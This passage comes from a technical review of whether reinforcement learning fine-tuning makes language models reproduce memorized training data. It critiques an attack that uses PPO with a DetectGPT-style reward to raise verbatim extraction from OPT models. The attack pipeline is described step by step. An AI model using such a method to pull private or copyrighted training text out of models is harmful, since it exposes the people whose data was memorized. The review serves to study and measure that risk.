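Refusals also affect the calculation, because recall is the share of requests that the model answers multiplied by its success rate on those answers. If a model goes from answering 20% of requests to answering 40%, and is right 10% of the time in both cases, recall doubles from 2% to 4%. Exposure has risen, but the model has not become any better at retrieving addresses. Refusal rates are also hard to measure. Zhang and Mireshghallah searched for set phrases such as "I can't", which works for direct requests but would miss a model that declines by returning an empty list.

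Decoys reveal extra guessing only if there are enough of them. If the model recovers none of 100 decoys, its true guessing rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. That hardly matters when recall of real addresses is 30%, but when recall is 4%, guessing could account for most of it. Ruling out a guessing rate above 0.5% takes about 600 decoys, with none recovered.

### Variation between training runs

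The interval from 3.2 to 5.0 covers only the uncertainty from sampling two fixed models. Reinforcement learning is also random, because the model samples the answers it trains on, so a second run from the same starting point will end with different weights. Drawing more samples from one fine-tuned model cannot show how much the runs would differ.

A single run can be misleading because results can vary widely between runs. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained an OLMo 2 checkpoint 16 times on another checkpoint's answers, with random rewards. Its accuracy on arithmetic problems started at 13.5% and rose by an average of 4.5 percentage points, but one run finished at 80%. These are accuracy scores under an unusual reward, so they don't predict how much exposure would vary.

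Oh and colleagues did not repeat their exposure experiments, on the grounds that 100,000 samples were enough to reduce bias. A sample that large reasonably addresses sampling error, but it doesn't measure variation between training runs. If three runs gave factors of 2, 4 and 8, each with a narrow interval, their average on the log scale would be 4, but the 95% interval for the typical factor would be 0.7 to 22. The narrow interval from one run is enough for a claim about that particular model, but a claim about the training method's effect needs the wide interval, and more runs to shrink it.

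### A sound protocol

Before training, the experimenter fixes the prompts, decoding settings, output length, matching rule, checkpoint to report and any filters. Pappu and colleagues, for example, filtered out targets that were shorter than 10 tokens or closely resembled their prompts.

The next step is to sample the reference model twice. With about 100 hits per draw, the second count divided by the first will usually fall between 0.76 and 1.32, so a fine-tuned model's ratio within that range is not evidence of amplification. The second draw is essential when the experimenter has selected "hidden" items that the reference model did not produce in the first. If each of 200 such items had a 5% chance of appearing, a second draw from the unchanged model would produce about 10 of them. Without that draw, an experimenter who found 10 in the fine-tuned model's output could mistake them for an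 effect of training.

Training needs several runs with different seeds (the numbers that set a run's random choices) and an equal number of control runs. The control runs use the same prompts and number of steps, but their reward is random, regardless of what the model writes. They show how much exposure changes when the reward carries no useful information.

Random reward can still change the model, however. Its updates should roughly cancel on average, but individual runs drift, and researchers disagree about whether clipping pushes the updates in a consistent direction. The prompts also affect the result. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues used questions made of random tokens, with 32 runs per condition. When the prompt kept its math instruction, accuracy rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

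Random rewards may even bring out memorized text. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) studied a model whose training data had included test problems, and found that uninformative or wrong rewards made the answers more predictable to the model and the questions less predictable. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that correct rewards gave steady improvement on newly generated problems, but random rewards did not. A control run with random rewards therefore can't replace the untouched reference model, and a good experiment compares against both.

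Finally, the experimenter counts distinct passages, checks decoys and refusals for every model, and reports the raw counts with both the ratio and the difference. Invented results might look like this:

| Model | Distinct passages per 100,000 samples | Factor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, first draw | 100 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Reference, second draw | 108 | 1.1 | +8 |
| Random reward, average of five runs | 150 (range 90 to 260) | 1.5 | +50 |
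| Reward under study, average of five runs | 400 (range 310 to 520) | 4.0 | +300 |

Here training raises exposure fourfold, and the reward under study produces 2.7 times as much exposure as a random reward. If the random-reward runs had averaged 390, exposure would still have risen fourfold, but what the reward favored would explain almost none of the rise.

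## Why could rewarding a model's own samples bring out memorized text?

A reward can increase exposure even if it is not based on whether text comes from the training data. One possible mechanism is reweighting, in which the reward favors memorized text more often than other text, so training shifts probability toward it. Another is improved access, in which training on some samples makes other stored content easier to retrieve, including content that the model never wrote during training and no reward scored. Reweighting follows from fairly simple mathematics, while the case for improved access rests on experiments.

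### Reweighting

Take a single prompt, and suppose that training finds the best possible trade-off between reward and the KL penalty. Let p₀ be the starting model's probability for a text, p the new probability, r the reward and β the strength of the penalty. The training objective is

Σ p × r − β × Σ p × ln(p / p₀)

with both sums over all possible texts. Now define another distribution, p* = p₀ × exp(r / β) ÷ Z, where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives r = β × ln(p* / p₀) + β × ln Z, and putting this into the objective turns it into

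β × ln Z − β × KL(p ‖ p*)

Training cannot change the first term. The KL divergence in the second is zero when p equals p* and positive otherwise, so the best the model can do is match p*:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r / β)

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, build their theory of self-training on this standard result. It also gives the amplification factor for any set of texts, such as the memorized ones:

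factor = average of exp(r / β) over the memorized texts ÷ average of exp(r / β) over all texts

Both averages use the starting model's probabilities.

Suppose 0.1% of what the model writes is memorized text. A test flags a share s = 0.8 of memorized texts and a share f = 0.1 of others, and the reward is 1 for flagged texts and 0 for the rest. Let exp(1/β) be 10, which means β is about 0.43. Flagged texts then have a weight of 10 and the rest a weight of 1. The average weight is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2 for memorized texts and about 1.91 for all texts. The share of memorized text in the output therefore grows by a factor of 8.2 / 1.91 ≈ 4.3, from 0.1% to 0.43%.

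With no penalty, the ideal model would write only flagged texts. The factor would then be s divided by the share of all texts that the test flags, or 0.8 / 0.1007 = 7.9. This is close to s/f, which is 8, because memorized texts are too rare to affect that share much.

| Reward | s | f | Factor when exp(1/β) = 10 | Factor with no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favors memorized text | 0.8 | 0.1 | 4.3 | 7.9 |
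| Same, with fewer false alarms | 0.8 | 0.01 | 7.5 | 74 |
| Uninformative | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Reversed | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

False alarms matter more than misses here. Catching every memorized text would raise the factor with no penalty only from 7.9 to 9.9, while cutting false alarms to a tenth of their current rate would raise it to 74. The penalty also limits the increase, so when the weights run from 1 to 10, no text can become more than ten times as likely.

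A reward can favor memorized text without testing for memorization. A reward for correct dates, for example, may favor memorized encyclopedia entries over invented ones, while a reward for original poetry would probably do the reverse. The model's existing habits may matter too. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2, an early language model, on tasks where either of two features of the prompt could predict the reward. The model tended to rely on whichever feature it could already detect more easily, which is what "extractable" means in the title. By analogy, a model might recite memorized text when that is the easiest way to earn a reward, but they didn't test this.

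Reweighting multiplies existing probabilities, so it can't do much to bring out a text that the model almost never writes. In the 4.3 example, each flagged text becomes 5.2 times as likely. A memorized passage that started at a probability of one in a thousand would still appear only about once in 190 samples, and one that started at 10⁻⁶⁰ would still be too rare for anyone to see.

In real training, the model also learns only from the samples it draws. In a run with 100,000 samples, a text with a probability of one in a million has about a one in ten chance of appearing. If it doesn't appear, the reward can't act on it directly. Real runs usually stop well short of the ideal distribution, too. With β at 0.001, a value that some researchers use, exp(1/β) has more than 400 digits, so the number of training steps limits the change far more than the penalty does.

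### When the reward is the model's own confidence

Huang and colleagues study a reward that uses no outside information: the log-probability that the starting model gives to its own answer. Substituting r = ln p₀ into the formula gives

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + 1/β)

With β = 1, training squares every probability and rescales the results. Huang and colleagues call this sharpening, because it moves the model toward the answers that were already most probable. They accept that self-training cannot create information. They argue that a model can quickly calculate the probability of a given answer, but finding its most probable answer may take an impractical amount of computation. Some knowledge could therefore be in the model but rarely appear in its samples, and training could make it appear more often.

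Sharpening could make memorized text much more likely. Suppose a memorized passage has a 0.5% chance of following some prompt, and a million other continuations share the remaining 99.5% equally. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one raises the passage's chance to 96%. The passage gains so much because all its probability is on one exact wording, whereas the probability of an ordinary idea is split among many wordings. The passage would also pass a greedy decoding test, since Huang and colleagues prove that greedy decoding always finds a response with a probability above one half.

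The result also depends on how likely the other replies are, though. If one bland reply has a probability of 2%, squaring raises the passage's probability only to about 6%. Sharpening further would push it toward zero, because the bland reply would take nearly all the probability. So a confidence reward might well bring out software licenses and stock phrases while making a rarer secret less likely to appear.

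Huang and colleagues tested the model's reasoning rather than its recitation of memorized text. In one experiment, they sampled 50 answers to each prompt, kept the most probable one, and fine-tuned the model on the answers they kept. Compared with the original model's greedy answers, accuracy for Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, rose by 19% on competition mathematics but only 1.8% on grade-school problems. Both figures come from the best checkpoint, so they probably overstate the improvement somewhat. In some other tests, picking the most probable answer lowered accuracy, partly because short answers tend to be more probable than long ones.

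In their theory, methods that learn only by sampling from the starting model need, in the worst case, a number of samples that grows in proportion to the average of 1/p₀, where p₀ is the starting model's probability of producing the best answer. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores can avoid this scaling in some idealized models, but it is unknown whether it would do so for a memorized passage in a real network.

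### When the reward carries no information

Under the formula, a random reward should not change exposure. However, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, describes an experiment in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, by 21.4 percentage points on the MATH-500 test. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse.

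One explanation is clipping, which GRPO shares with PPO. If clipping limits a token to 1.2 times its old probability, a token at 80% can rise to 96%, but a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. *Exploration vs Exploitation* describes the argument that this favors responses that were already likely, and so draws on knowledge the model already had. It also cites work that finds the effect too small to provide a signal and credits the strength of the starting model instead.

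Contamination is the explanation that matters most for exposure. *Reasoning or Memorization?* reports that when Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest exactly 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Both models scored 0% on a newer test. The Qwen model had evidently memorized many of the older problems, and random rewards may have led it to retrieve their answers. The paper also gives another reason for the apparent gain from reinforcement learning. The Qwen model did much worse when prompts used a chat format it had never trained on, and much of the gain only restored the accuracy it already had without that format.

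*Spurious Rewards Paradox* comes closest to measuring exposure. It follows questions that the Qwen model got wrong before training with a faulty reward and right afterwards. When prompted with part of a MATH-500 question, the trained model completed the text better than the original did, but it showed no visible improvement on the newer test. This suggests that reinforcement learning can bring out stored text even when the reward carries no useful information. But recall is especially likely to have improved on questions whose answers improved, so the result is weak evidence about the average change. The paper also treats a test called MinervaMath as contaminated because accuracy rose sharply there. A sharp rise under a faulty reward is not enough to prove memorization, and *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that the model could complete only 0.37% of the test's problems when given the first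 60% of each.

### Improved access

The reweighting formula treats every prompt separately. A real network uses the same weights for all of them, so training on one question can change the answer to another. If reinforcement learning improves how the model retrieves memorized facts, it might recall some that never came up during that training.

Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, tested this with PopQA, a set of factual questions. They counted how often each question's subject and answer appear close together in Dolma, a public training corpus, and kept only questions that Qwen3-8B-Instruct, an open model, had answered wrongly in all three attempts. The subject and answer never appeared together for the 731 training questions. They appeared together more than 100 times for each of the 208 test questions,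 so the model had probably seen those facts often but could not produce them. The two sets also covered different relations, with training questions about directors, screenwriters, genres, producers and authors, and test questions about composers, parents and capitals, among other things.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the model in six ways on the same questions:

| Training method | Source of the answers it trained on | Correct test answers | Recall |
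|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Supplied with the questions | 2 of 208 | 0.96% |
| Rejection sampling, one round | The starting model's correct samples | 5 of 208 | 2.40% |
| GRPO, samples never refreshed | The starting model's samples | 7 of 208 | 3.37% |
| GRPO, refreshed once per pass through the data | A recent version's samples | 16 of 208 | 7.69% |
| Rejection sampling, repeated | The current model's correct samples | 20 of 208 | 9.62% |
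| Online GRPO | The current model's samples | 21 of 208 | 10.1% |

Training on self-generated data did little by itself. One round of rejection sampling beat supervised fine-tuning by three questions, which could easily be chance. Fresh data made the difference, with repeated rejection sampling beating the single round by 7.2 percentage points (95% interval 3.4 to 11.5). Online GRPO and repeated rejection sampling differed by one question, so learning from wrong answers as well as right ones seems to have added little. Fully fresh GRPO samples beat samples refreshed once per pass by 2.4 points (interval −2.4 to 7.2), so it is unclear whether refreshing more than once per pass helped.

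In the ideal version of reweighting, a second round of filtering has no effect, because the first has already removed every wrong answer. In practice, fresh samples could help because the starting model may never answer a hard question correctly in its first batch. If training on easier questions improves its approach, later batches will contain correct answers to harder ones, and the model can learn from those too. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment measures only the outcome.

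Oddly, the model earned reward on training questions about facts it had supposedly never seen. Some correct answers must have been either lucky guesses, which are quite possible for genres, or facts that were in the model's real training data but missing from Dolma. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their counts are only a proxy for what the model had seen.

The starting recall of 0% may be slightly too low, because the test set contains only questions that the model had failed three times, but the low scores after supervised fine-tuning suggest that this effect is small. Guessing is a more serious concern, because the reward gave full marks if an accepted answer appeared anywhere in the response, so a model could learn to name several candidates. A few test questions, such as those about religion or sport, have only a handful of likely answers. Held-out questions about facts absent from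 the corpus would make a good control, as decoy email addresses do. The intervals also cover only the choice of questions, not variation between training runs.

Still, the effect appeared in a second, larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, where recall reached 7.05% with online GRPO and 0.64% with supervised fine-tuning. Other evidence suggests that models store more facts than they readily produce. Zhang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, what various medical codes mean. Its accuracy was 54.1% when it answered directly. When they prompted it to recall each code's chapter and category first, accuracy rose to 71.7% with no change to the weights. They think reinforcement learning teaches this sort of step-by-step search. However, the questions were multiple choice, so remembering just the category may often have been enough to eliminate the wrong options.

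Recalling a fact is different from reciting a text. A model can correctly name a composer in words that appear nowhere in its training data, and a count of 50-token copies would miss that answer. The test facts were also common, each appearing more than 100 times in the corpus, while a private detail may appear once or twice. It isn't obvious how searching through categories would help a model reproduce a paragraph's exact wording. An email address is an intermediate case, since it is a short fact with only one correct spelling. Zhang and Mireshghallah tested whether harmless training brings out email addresses.

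### New ability or redistributed probability?

In a closely related debate, researchers have argued since 2025 about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued for the second view. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Models trained with RLVR did better on the first attempt, but the base models they were trained from overtook them when both had enough attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. They also found that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, although that check used only two problems.

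Shifting probability among a model's possible outputs is enough to produce this crossover. Suppose training raises the success rate on one problem from 10% to 60% and lowers it on another from 1% to 0.01%. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 5.5% to 30%. With 256 attempts, the untrained model will almost certainly solve the first problem and has a 92% chance of solving the second, while the trained model's chance on the second is about 2.5%. A KL penalty doesn't necessarily prevent this loss. When Yue and colleagues added one with β = 0.001, single-attempt accuracy was similar but pass@128 was much lower than without it.

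*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) disputes their conclusion. It reports that some problems the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, while others that had been solvable were lost. It argues that pass@256 falls because the model trains too much on problems it can already solve, and that the model can gain new ability even as pass@256 falls. The losses are real, but the gains are weaker evidence than they appear, because a model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem will fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time. A second set of 256 attempts from the same starting model would solve nearly a quarter of such problems without any further training. The paper's other experiment is more persuasive. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the starting model's on difficult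 tests.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, found no narrowing in the range of problems a small OLMo 2 model could solve. Between an early checkpoint and the end of training, single-attempt accuracy on grade-school problems rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, or three more problems out of 128. Simple classifiers trained to detect arithmetic mistakes from the model's internal activations worked about equally well throughout, which fits the view that training changed what the model said more than how it represented errors. But this is a weak test of that view, because the first checkpoint had already had 200 steps of reinforcement learning and the model changed little after it.

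Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning improves simple skills until the model can combine them into solutions it could not reach before. If a solution takes ten steps and each succeeds 60% of the time, the whole solution works 0.6% of the time. At 90% per step, it works 35% of the time. One could call this a new ability or an improvement in ten existing ones.

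The same arithmetic applies to memorized passages. In the earlier 50-token example, raising each token's probability from 90% to 98% would lift the chance of a complete copy from about 0.5% to 36%. A passage can therefore go from very rare to common in the model's outputs without the model taking in any new information. Yin and colleagues built their detection method on this premise. Exposure can rise if Yue and colleagues are right, because the text is already in the model, and also if their critics are right, because a new retrieval skill would work on memorized text too.

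The dispute matters more for whether exposure rises or falls. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) distinguishes between making reliable solutions more reliable, preserving rare ones and discovering new ones. It argues that ordinary RLVR can erase rare solutions while improving average accuracy. If memorized text behaves the same way, a passage that appeared once in ten samples before training may become routine, while one that appeared once in ten thousand may disappear. Exposure would then rise in a test with a few attempts per prompt and fall in a test with thousands.

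## What happened when models were rewarded for text resembling their training data?

The idea of using reinforcement learning to expose a model's pre-training data comes from Oh and colleagues, who released a preprint in February 2024 and a journal version, in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security*, in October 2025. All six of their models belong to OPT, an older family that Meta released in 2022, and the largest has 13 billion parameters. The trained weights of one of them, seclab-yonsei's *amplifying-exposure-opt-6.7b* (2023), have been on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, since 1 October 2023.

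The experiment simulates an attacker who can fine-tune a model and read its probabilities, but has never seen its training data. Anyone who downloads an open model with a private training set is in this position. The attacker wants the model to output more training text of any kind, even if it gets worse at everything else.

### From samples to a reward

An attacker without the training data can't check whether a sample copies it, so the reward has to rely on an indirect sign. Oh and colleagues took their sign from DetectGPT, a method for recognizing machine-written text. They assumed that if a model's output looks human-written, it is more likely to contain copied human writing.

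The model first writes 100,000 texts from an empty prompt. A second language model then makes ten altered copies of each text by blanking out short runs of words, about 15% of the text in all, and filling the gaps with its own guesses. The model under attack calculates the log-probability of every version, which gives

perturbation discrepancy = log p(text) − average log p(altered copies)

DetectGPT's premise is that a model finds its own wording more probable than an edited version of it. A high score therefore suggests machine writing, and Oh and colleagues treat a low score as a sign of training data. (Whether it is one is a separate question from whether exposure rose.)

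Next, they sort the texts by score and pair each text in the lower half with one in the upper half. They label the lower-scoring text "chosen" and the other "rejected". In one published pair, the chosen text is a rambling essay about business schools with a score of −1.81, and the rejected text is an online chat about baking bread with a score of 0.86. Pairing across the two halves keeps the scores in each pair well apart, which helps because they are noisy estimates from ten altered copies, compared with 100 in the original DetectGPT.

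Oh and colleagues then use the pairs to train a reward model, which starts as a copy of OPT-350M and learns to predict which text in a pair is the chosen one. After one pass through the data, it was right on average on 63% to 69% of unseen pairs, depending on which OPT model had written them, compared with about 50% before training. These averages exclude failed training runs, which the researchers repeated until they had five valid results for each model. They argue, reasonably, that an attacker could repeat failed runs too.

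In the last stage, PPO trains the OPT model to write texts that the reward model scores highly. This stage uses the perturbation discrepancy only indirectly, through the reward model's rough approximation of it. Oh and colleagues skipped the supervised fine-tuning that normally comes first in RLHF because it teaches a chat format and their test uses an empty prompt.

### More copies at every size

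Oh and colleagues then sampled 100,000 texts from each trained model and counted those with a match of at least 50 tokens in the training data. The intervals below are calculated from their results using the earlier formula for a ratio of two counts.

| Model | Copies before | Copies after | Factor | 95% sampling interval | Factor for distinct passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 101 | 169 | 1.7 | 1.3 to 2.1 | 2.5 |
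| OPT-350M | 207 | 325 | 1.6 | 1.3 to 1.9 | 2.1 |
| OPT-1.3B | 97 | 775 | 8.0 | 6.5 to 9.9 | 8.4 |
| OPT-2.7B | 127 | 517 | 4.1 | 3.4 to 4.9 | 4.4 |
| OPT-6.7B | 145 | 545 | 3.8 | 3.1 to 4.5 | 3.7 |
| OPT-13B | 193 | 786 | 4.1 | 3.5 to 4.8 | 2.6 |

Exposure rose in all six models, and none of the intervals comes near 1, so luck in sampling doesn't explain the rise.

The last column counts each training passage once, however many outputs copy it. The two smallest models look better by this measure because their reference versions often copied the same passages. OPT-125M's 101 original copies came from only 56 passages. The opposite happened with OPT-13B, whose 786 copies after training came from 425 passages, so nearly half repeated a passage that another output had already copied.

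### Longer matches

The copies also became longer. Adding up the results for all six models gives 600,000 samples before training and 600,000 after:

| Length of match in tokens | Copies before | Copies after | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 63 | 452 | 1,123 | 2.5 |
| 64 to 127 | 356 | 1,412 | 4.0 |
| 128 to 191 | 24 | 208 | 8.7 |
| 192 to 255 | 38 | 368 | 9.7 |
| 256 (the whole output) | 0 | 6 | undefined |

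The increase was largest in the four models with more than a billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, 9 of their 400,000 samples contained a match of 128 tokens or more, and afterwards 441 did. An attacker who simply drew more samples from the original model would find this increase harder to match than the overall increase.

Some of these long matches are repeats. OPT-1.3B produced 139 matches of 192 to 255 tokens. In a separate comparison, 117 of its copies shared that many tokens with text from the reference model, but only one reference output had a training match of that length. The trained model most likely wrote one long passage repeatedly. The results for OPT-6.7B are better evidence. It had 151 matches of at least 128 tokens, and removing every repeat from its results eliminates only 68 copies of any length. At least 83 of its long matches therefore come from different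 passages, compared with a single long match before training.

The sampling rule probably prevented some long matches in both versions of each model. It stopped any three-token sequence from appearing twice in the same output, so a model could not fully reproduce a passage that repeats such a sequence, even if it had memorized the passage.

### Where the text came from

Reddit comments make up about 72% of the bytes that Oh and colleagues searched, so they compared sources by copies per gigabyte. Wikipedia had the highest rate, and its rate rose about 7.2-fold after training. They found no copies from film subtitles or a set of generated mathematics problems.

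They print four examples of memorized text from the trained models:

- a standard disclaimer from the background section of a patent
- a sign-up notice from Postmedia, a Canadian newspaper company
- a "fair use" copyright notice
- a request for tips from a celebrity news site

All four are boilerplate that appears on many pages. The text around them can be entirely made up. The copyright notice, for instance, follows a muddled news story in which Barack Obama speaks at the 2004 funeral of Martin Luther King Jr., who was killed in 1968.

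Four examples are not a representative sample, and other copies may be more sensitive. Oh and colleagues did not count names, addresses or other private details, so their results are weak evidence about personal data.

### How far to trust "four to eight-fold"

The paper's abstract reports a four- to eight-fold increase for models with more than a billion parameters. This fits the raw counts if 3.8 is rounded to 4, but it makes the typical result sound larger than it was, because three of the four models are close to 4 and only OPT-1.3B is near 8. For distinct passages, the increase ranges from 2.6-fold to 8.4-fold.

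OPT-1.3B's factor is so large partly because it started with only 97 copies, the fewest of any model. OPT-350M started with 207, despite having about a quarter as many parameters. After training, OPT-1.3B and OPT-13B had almost the same number of copies (775 and 786), but OPT-1.3B had started with half as many. If it had started with 155, the average for the other five models, its factor would have been 5.0. The low count isn't a sampling accident, since another 100,000 samples would probably give between 78 and 116 copies. The eight-fold rise is therefore real for this model, but it is a poor guide to the method's effect on other models.

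The results don't support Oh and colleagues' suggestion that the attack works better on larger models. The factors are higher above a billion parameters than below, but they are flat from 2.7 to 13 billion. For distinct passages, OPT-13B's factor of 2.6 is barely above OPT-125M's 2.5. OPT-13B was also trained with larger batches than the other models, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable.

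The analysis of model size also contains a mistake. The first version of the preprint fits straight lines to the counts and reports R², the share of the variation that a line accounts for, as 0.65 for the reference models and 0.09 for the trained ones. Recalculating from the published counts, with model size on a logarithmic scale, gives 0.09 for the reference models and 0.65 for the trained ones. Starting exposure therefore had almost no relationship with size in this experiment, although earlier research had found that larger models memorize more. The second version of the preprint omits both R² values.

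Even the most exposed model copied known training text in only 0.79% of its outputs. An attacker could get roughly as many copies from the original OPT-13B by drawing about 407,000 samples instead of 100,000, without preparing a million altered texts or training two models. Oh and colleagues identified the copies by searching the training data. An attacker doesn't have that data, and would have trouble telling the copies from the more than 99% of outputs that contained no match.

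The biggest gap in the evidence is the lack of repeated and control runs. Each model went through the full training only once, so the intervals in the table leave out variation between runs. Still, exposure rose in all six models, which would have a 1 in 64 chance of happening if training were equally likely to raise or lower it. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly secure for OPT under this recipe, but its size for any one model is much less certain.

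Without control runs, it is also unclear how much of the rise came from what the reward favored. Oh and colleagues didn't train any models with random rewards or with reversed labels, which they propose as a defense. Any PPO training from an empty prompt might have increased copying in these models.

The search also covered only ten of OPT's twelve source datasets, so the counts are too low. The factors of increase could be too high or too low, because training seems to have changed which sources the models copied. The 7.2-fold rise for Wikipedia, for example, is larger than the overall rise for every model except OPT-1.3B.

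### Better memory or a change of style?

Oh and colleagues argue that their training "enhances memorization". To support this, they count the distinct passages in the outputs, compare the trained models' copies with text from the reference models, and measure the variety of everything the models wrote.

In the second check, between 70.3% and 98.0% of the copies from the four larger models shared fewer than 64 tokens with the reference models' text. Oh and colleagues call these copies unique, which is too generous because a copy counts as an extraction at 50 tokens but as an overlap only at 64. If both versions of a model produced the same 55-token notice, the trained model's copy would normally count as unique. Matches of 50 to 63 tokens were common (347 of OPT-13B's 786 copies), so the true share of new passages could be much lower.

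The third check is more informative. Self-BLEU, a score for how much a model's outputs resemble one another, fell by 6% to 21%, and the share of distinct word sequences rose. The outputs therefore became more varied, and the models did not collapse into repeating a few paragraphs. This also counts against the simplest version of the sharpening explanation, since concentrating probability on the most likely texts should make outputs more alike.

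Training probably did not reinforce each copied passage individually. The PPO stage used about 24,000 text pairs. If OPT-1.3B wrote one sample for each pair and copied training text at its final, higher rate from the start, it would have produced only about 186 copies during PPO. The test afterwards found 621 distinct copied passages. The model had presumably never produced most of them during PPO, so the reward could not have acted on them directly.

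Something broader must have changed. The model may have become better at retrieving memorized text in general, or it may simply have started writing different kinds of text. Suppose a model writes in the style of a patent 1% of the time, and a tenth of those outputs include the standard disclaimer. If training raises the share of patents to 5%, copies of the disclaimer increase fivefold, although the model has not memorized it any better. The example pair, in which an essay was preferred to an online chat, and the rise in Wikipedia text both point toward this second explanation. Such a shift would still increase exposure, but without increasing memorization, and none of the three checks can tell the two apart.

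A targeted test could distinguish better access to the training data from a change in style. Given the same opening lines, the trained model should complete more passages than the reference model if its access had improved, and about as many if only its style had changed.

### An impossible length

Oh and colleagues also report that the longest match grew from 885 words before training to 1,163 words after it. Neither number is possible, because every output was 256 tokens long and a word takes up at least one token. They state that the lengths are in words rather than tokens.

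The lengths reported in words may really be in characters. A match of 1,163 characters over 256 tokens would average about 4.5 characters per token, which is normal for English. Both versions of the preprint contain the error, and the website of the Yonsei AI Security Lab, where the work was done under Taekyoung Kwon, lists the journal article without a correction. The mistake doesn't affect the main counts, which use tokens and never exceed 256, but the 1,163-word figure isn't evidence that the attack recovers very long passages.

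### No replication yet

Nobody appears to have replicated the experiment, tried it on newer models or published a version using DPO. Oh et al. listed DPO among the methods they wanted to test but didn't have time for.

Zhang and Mireshghallah did the closest work on newer models, but they rewarded correct facts and tested email recall, which is too different to confirm or refute the OPT results. *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026) does use DPO, but it adds pairs that favor privacy and examines whether they affect signs of memorization. Pappu and colleagues tested a close relative of DPO, but they measured how often models reproduced the preference data itself.

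The trained weights are public, so a partial check would take little compute. Anyone with a copy of the training data could sample the 6.7-billion-parameter model from seclab-yonsei again, measure the matches correctly, and run the test with opening lines. Finding out how much the result varies between training runs, or whether a random reward would have the same effect, would require training new models.

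## Did the reward in that experiment identify training data?

The reward probably did not identify training data, at least where that data was text the model could copy word for word. Oh and colleagues rewarded texts with a low perturbation discrepancy, reasoning that a low score suggests human writing and that human writing suggests training data. But a well-known test for training data uses essentially the same score and treats a high value as a sign of training data. Exposure rose anyway, and the cause remains unclear.

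### What DetectGPT measures

*DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced perturbation discrepancy to tell whether a particular model had written a passage. This score is the log-probability the model gives the passage minus the average log-probability it gives slightly edited versions. Text that the model wrote tends to be near a local maximum of log-probability, so most small edits lower the log-probability and the score is clearly positive. Edits to human writing may raise or lower the log-probability, and the score tends toward zero.

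The score works well for this purpose. When Mitchell and colleagues had OPT-2.7B continue the openings of news articles, it separated the continuations from the human originals with an AUROC of 0.97. (OPT-2.7B is also one of the six models that Oh and colleagues trained.)

However, Oh and colleagues used the score for a different comparison, since every text they scored came from the model and any human writing in it was copied. A 50-token copy fills about a fifth of a 256-token output. Mitchell and colleagues imitated human editing by replacing parts of machine-written articles with another model's text, and the AUROC was still above 0.8 with nearly a quarter of the text replaced. An output with one short copied passage could therefore still look machine-written overall.

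Oh and colleagues' paper also describes the relation inconsistently. Its background section states that the score approaches zero for machine-written text, which is the reverse of DetectGPT. The procedure correctly selects the lower score, so the error in the explanation did not affect the labels.

### The same score with the opposite meaning

Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison*, used nearly the same calculation to detect training data. Their neighbourhood attack replaces a word in the text with a plausible alternative, repeats this to get 100 "neighbours", and compares the model's loss on the original with its average loss on the neighbours. Loss is negative log-probability, so the rule amounts to

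training data if log p(text) − average log p(neighbours) > threshold

The neighbours should be about as plausible as the original to anyone who knows the language. If the model gives the original a much higher probability, it probably trained on that exact wording.

Suppose a model writes two 50-token texts. The first is a memorized copyright notice in which every token has a 90% probability. Altering seven tokens lowers the probability of each of those seven to 0.1% and leaves the others at 90%. The second is an invented essay in which every token has a 10% probability, and its altered copies happen to be slightly more probable than the original.

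| | Memorized notice | Invented essay |
|---|---|---|
| log p(text) | −5.3 | −115.1 |
| Average log p(altered copies) | −52.9 | −113.0 |
| Perturbation discrepancy | 47.6 | −2.1 |
| Neighbourhood attack | Training data | Not training data |
| Oh and colleagues' label | Rejected | Chosen |

The reward would then teach the model to write fewer notices and more essays, although only the notice is a copy.

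Oh and colleagues name the neighbourhood attack as the closest related work, and correctly report that training texts have a lower loss than their altered copies. They say their own method differs because it needs no threshold and aims to increase a model's vulnerability instead of measuring it. They don't mention that their method rewards the opposite pattern, a higher loss relative to the altered copies.

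The shared formula is no coincidence. Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks*, prove that, under idealized conditions, one quantity is the best possible test for both machine-written text and training data:

model's probability for the text ÷ the text's probability in human writing

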